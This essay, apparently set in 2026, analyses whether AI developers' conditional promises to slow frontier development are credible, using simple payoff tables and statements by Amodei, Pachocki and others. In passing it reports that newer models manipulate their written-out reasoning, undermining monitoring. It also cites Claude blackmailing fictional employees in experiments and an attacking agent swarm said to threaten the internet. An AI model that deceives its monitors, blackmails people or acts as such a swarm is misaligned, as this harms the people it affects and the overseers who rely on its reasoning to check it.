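OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some of their work for a few weeks in 2026. When critics ask why they don't stop for longer, developers usually reply that they would if their rivals did too. This is their strongest reply, because they admit that racing is dangerous and explain how a company could believe that and race anyway. But the promise depends on what rivals do, like Anthropic's current promises to delay, so a company that expects its rivals to refuse can make it without expecting to have to slow down.

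### When the offer can work

Suppose two developers each choose whether to slow down or race, and the numbers show how good the result is for each of them.

| | B slows | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 3 |
| **A races** | A gets 3, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

A should slow if B will slow (a payoff of 4 rather than 3) and race if B will race (2 rather than 1). If p is the chance that B slows, A expects 4p + (1 − p) from slowing and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so slowing is better when p is more than 50%. Two developers who both want to slow down will therefore race if each gives the other only a 40% chance of slowing. A believable promise could prevent this, since it only has to raise each developer's estimate from 40% to just over 50%.

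If racing alone is worth 5 instead of 3, racing is better by 1 whatever p is, so A would race even if it were certain that B would slow. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't help. Somebody outside the race has to make racing less attractive, for instance with a penalty of more than 1. If inspectors catch only 30% of cheats, the penalty has to be more than about 3.3.

Whether the payoff from racing alone is 3 or 5 depends largely on how dangerous the developer thinks its AI is. A developer that races past a cautious rival wins the market but also faces the risks of an AI it built in a hurry. A frightening accident could lower the payoff from 5 to 3, and a bigger commercial prize could raise it from 3 to 5. The size of the benefits cancelled out when the question was who ought to build AI, but it matters here because these are the developers' own payoffs.

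In both versions, A does better if B slows, whatever A plans to do itself. A developer that intended to race would still call for a slowdown, so outsiders can infer very little about its plans from the call.

Developers can also react to each other over time, which makes cooperation easier. Suppose the payoffs are monthly and racing alone is worth 5. A developer that cheats gains 1 for every month it goes unnoticed, then loses 2 for every month after the other side finds out and starts racing again. In a 12-month slowdown, it comes out ahead only if the cheating stays hidden for more than eight months. This assumes that a few months' lead can't decide the contest. If recursive self-improvement makes a short lead decisive, inspectors have to catch cheating much faster.

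### From an option to a plan

Anthropic made an offer of this kind on 4 June, in *When AI Builds Itself*. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the Anthropic Institute reported that Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged. They wanted the world to have the option of slowing down, and thought an effective slowdown would probably be good, but warned that a slowdown that let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. If people could check that other developers at or near the frontier had slowed, they wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause".

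"We expect that we would" is a forecast rather than a promise. But Favaro and Clark were candid about what a real agreement would need. Several well-funded labs in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and each would have to be able to check on the others. Training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. The labs would also need to have it settled what triggers the pause, what ends it, and who decides. Favaro and Clark added that a pause by one lab would mainly change which lab was ahead. OpenAI's partial pauses later that year don't seem to have changed even that ordering.

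In late July, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, Mowshowitz stresses that the signatories were asking for preparation, not for anyone to slow down yet. Amodei signed the letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. By one count, the signatories included about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, while xAI was notably absent.

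The letter begins with conditional optimism, saying that AI could help create a much better future but that this isn't guaranteed. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, objected to that opening. He said that experts disagree about whether the chance that AI destroys civilisation is 2–20% or more than 90%, and that engineers who disagreed like that about a bridge wouldn't begin a joint statement by saying it could greatly improve people's commutes. Mowshowitz found some of Soares's criticism too harsh, because the vague wording let people with very different fears sign the same letter. That is a good defence of the wording, but it also means that the signatures don't show when any of the signatories would want to slow down.

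The word "pace" is also weaker than it sounds. In Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, the researcher Daniel Eth compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not attaching a giant rocket engine to the back. On that reading, a developer could build AI faster than it does today and still keep a promise to pace it.

OpenAI's chief scientist was more worried about the current speed. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) argued that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed for much longer. One of his reasons is that OpenAI is gradually losing its main way of checking its models, reading the reasoning they write out as they work. Newer models are better at manipulating that reasoning and can do more without it. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards, which auditors, governments or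 international bodies could enforce. He also said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, so his offer depends less on rivals than Anthropic's does.

Yet Pachocki sees a strong argument for training much smarter models quickly, because people will need them to defend against other AI. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and some agents may soon pursue goals of their own. He warns against using this argument as an excuse for recklessness, but he also says OpenAI is directing its research towards recursive self-improvement because that is the only way to stay at the frontier.

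Defence would still be needed during a slowdown, because attackers could use existing models. But this is mainly a reason to give defenders the best current models, as Pachocki also recommends. Defenders need much smarter models only if attackers are about to get them, and a slowdown that held would delay that too. The difficult case is a secret project outside the agreement, which could develop smarter models than the defenders have.

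### Amodei's three steps and five principles

Six days after Pachocki's essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for companies to slow the rate at which they make AI more capable. He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
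3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the problem of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Puel (2026), in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*, describes this as the first time a lab had promised to act unilaterally, though modestly. The commitment was modest, but Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause was also unilateral, and Anthropic would have had to give up much more to keep it.

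Altman and Musk quickly agreed with Amodei. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would let in outside evaluators too, while Musk wrote, "Dario is right." Altman's endorsement is worth more because outsiders can check whether OpenAI lets evaluators in. Musk also sells Anthropic a lot of computing capacity, so he had a commercial reason to be friendly.

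Amodei's sequel of 30 November outlined a law with five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. The speed limit, the most concrete of these, would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one (Parekh 2026, in *AI*). A company that trained such a model every three months would have to do its research without its newest model at least two-thirds of the time. That is a serious restriction, much tougher than the 14-day wait Anthropic has adopted voluntarily.

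In the same essay, Amodei says his "Race to the Top" does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he also writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", so he still accepts the build-first argument for countries, though he rejects it for companies.

On 6 December, Amodei said that neither Anthropic nor the American industry should pause alone, but that he would support a pause that was truly global and verifiable (杨, 2026, *Anthropic CEO：除非全球一起暂停AI研发，否则我们也不停*). Such a pause would have to include China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes him calling the chances "very low" but adding that "we should try". He would rather slow AI worldwide through a mix of measures, including national regulation, chip controls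 and limits on distillation (EconoTimes, 2026, *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*).

### What changed after January

Some of Amodei's views have changed a great deal since his January essay, which ruled out a substantial slowdown.

| | January 2026 | September to December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Slowing AI | Only a "slight moderation" is possible | Necessary, and an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk |
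| Rules for American companies | A common legal framework, in one sentence | Five principles, including a compulsory wait |
| An agreement with China to stop | He can't see how anyone could get one | Very unlikely, but worth trying |
| Halting AI | Untenable | "Infeasible and undesirable", though he would back a verifiable global pause |
| Pausing alone | Others would carry on | Others would carry on |
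| Chip controls on China | Yes | Yes |

He gives two reasons for the change, both about danger. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps build its successors. The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face behaved like a "fanatically devoted collective". He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

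These are good reasons to want a slowdown more. But in January his main objection was that a slowdown wouldn't work, because nobody could enforce one and China would carry on. A hack of an American company doesn't make Chinese training runs any easier to inspect. If a substantial slowdown is feasible now, it was probably more feasible in January than he said.

He could answer that danger does affect feasibility, because governments that are frightened of AI gain less by racing alone. On this view, the accident changed some of the table's 5s to 3s. That is plausible, and his critics raised the same point in January when they asked how governments' views would change after a frightening accident.

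Amodei also defends his earlier opposition to a pause. He says nobody in 2023 would have known what to do with the extra time, because studying alignment in such weak models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable view of 2023, but it doesn't explain his opposition in January 2026, when he was already describing experiments in which Claude blackmailed fictional employees.

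Amodei still opposes halting AI because authoritarian states must not build it first, its benefits are great, and he believes that people can build it safely. A verifiable global pause would remove the first reason for as long as it lasted, and the third is a reason to resume eventually. A temporary pause would only delay the benefits. Even if only people alive today count, the reduction in risk needed to justify a year's delay is less than one percentage point, and Amodei says that an extra year or two could reduce the risk greatly. So by his own account a temporary global pause looks desirable, which is closer to what he said in December than to the word "undesirable" a week earlier.

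### "Already free to slow down"

David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, replied to calls for a slowdown that the companies are already free to slow down. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) lists the same complaint among the first reactions to the July letter, along with accusations of virtue signalling and naivety about China.

Sacks is right that no law forces Anthropic to train its next model on schedule, as the pauses of 2026 show. He is also right that companies can move more of their staff and chips into safety research without an agreement. But competitors that agreed to hold back their products could be breaking competition law, which is why Amodei says that some kinds of coordination need the government's support. A company that slows down alone gets 1, the worst result in the table, while its rival gets 3 or 5. Pointing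 out that a company is free to slow down alone therefore doesn't answer a request for help in reaching 4.

Other critics suspect a commercial motive. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of wanting to stop open-source AI and concentrate power in Anthropic. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down. A rule that freezes everyone's position benefits the leader most. Sacks had already accused Amodei in August of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. Amodei has answered this kind of criticism by saying that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies (Fortune, 2026).

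Anthropic's proposals are consistent with both sincerity and self-interest. A compulsory wait before using new models for research would hurt Anthropic more than most developers, since its models already write most of its code. But the power to block unsafe models, which Anthropic also wants, could hurt open-weight developers most, because they can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

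An offer made from a selfish motive can still be worth something. The offer in the first version of the table works because both developers prefer 4 to 3, and a company that profits from a slowdown has a reason to stick to it. An offer is a problem when its terms favour the company making it so much that its rivals would be foolish to accept.

### Would China refuse?

The most common objection to a slowdown is that China won't pause, as Treasury Secretary Bessent has said. In the second version of the table, where the payoff for racing alone is 5, he would be right to expect each side to race unless somebody enforced an agreement. In the first version, repeating his prediction helps make it true. Every American official who does so lowers China's estimate of p, and Chinese leaders who believe that America will never pause have less reason to pause themselves.

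There is some evidence that China's government will at least cooperate on safety. Amodei praises the White House for taking steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which it announced around a Chinese state visit in September. A hotline is useful to two countries whether they are racing each other or want to stop, and it requires almost no sacrifice from either. It is therefore weak evidence that China would slow down, but it counts against the view that asking is pointless. Agreeing to let foreigners inspect Chinese data centres would be much stronger evidence.

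Britain may provide a better test. 杨 also reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's G20 presidency next year to seek an agreement on global AI safety rules. If there is a draft, China will have to accept particular clauses or object to them, and people will no longer have to guess its position.

America might also be able to slow down somewhat without China's agreement. *America First* points out that some of the people who say China would overtake America in a slowdown also say that Chinese progress depends on American models. If Chinese companies rely on distillation, slower progress in America means weaker models for them to copy. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly argues for starting with rules at home and extending them abroad later.

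The effect could be large. Suppose American companies went at half speed for a year while Chinese companies continued at full speed. An American lead of seven months, measured in progress at today's pace, would shrink to one. If slower American progress also reduced China's speed by a quarter, the lead would shrink only to four. Nobody knows whether a quarter is realistic, and the reduction would probably get smaller as Chinese companies approached the frontier and had less to copy. But Bessent's objection is much stronger against a long halt than against a year at half speed.

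### Testing the offer

A serious offer to slow down has specific terms. *Coordinated pausing*, by Alaga and Schuett, proposes a simple kind of trigger, in which developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and a failed test sets off the pause. Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait is specific enough for a legislator to vote on, but "a truly global and verifiable pause" is not until somebody says how long it would last and what would count as verified. Favaro and Clark had already named the missing details in June.

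Rivals also have to be able to meet the terms. Amodei's offer to China is weakest on this point. He wants to seek China's cooperation on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", so China would be agreeing to slow down while America kept restricting its supply of chips. The table gives both sides 4 for slowing together, but a country that expected to be stuck in second place might value that at only 2, which is no better than racing. Amodei can reply that the controls preserve the lead that makes it safe for America to slow down, and that they press China to negotiate. That pressure would be stronger if America said what China could do to get the controls relaxed.

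Somebody must also be able to check whether companies have slowed down. Anthropic has already begun working with embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors matter only because the government can impose serious penalties. Whether evaluators need such penalties behind them depends on the payoff from racing alone. If it is 3, they can make a slowdown work by assuring each company that the others have slowed, but if it is 5, they need penalties as well. And evaluators inside American companies can't check what is happening in a Chinese data centre.

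A company's lobbying should match its promise. Anthropic's has moved in the right direction. In June, Amodei wanted a federal law to override state laws on the safety matters it covered. By November, Lotz reports, he wanted federal law mainly to set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. He also opposes weakening companies' liability for the harm they cause. But the three bills Mowshowitz lists as Amodei's specific requests, the Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills, are about chips and China. His proposed rules for American companies are still what he calls "an early outline". Anthropic will be easier to judge when Congress considers a bill that would slow it down, especially if a weaker bill is also available.

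Finally, a company that wants its promise believed should give something up first. Anthropic has delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, and 杨 adds that it is moving more than 100 people from core research and development into safety, alignment and monitoring. These are real sacrifices, but the people being moved are only about 2% of the roughly 5,600 employees it had in July. Karpf complains that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's flotation, which went ahead on 19 November. Eleven days later, Amodei announced the training delay and the 14-day wait, and the company's shares rose by about 8%. One morning's trading proves little, but investors evidently didn't think he had given up much.

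Anthropic could make its offer more convincing by adopting the 60-day wait now, for a fixed period, and inviting OpenAI and Google to join before that period ends. If they refused, Anthropic would have lost some ground for a few months but gained evidence for its claim that only a law will work. If they accepted, Anthropic would have shown that American companies can slow down together before anyone reaches an agreement with China.
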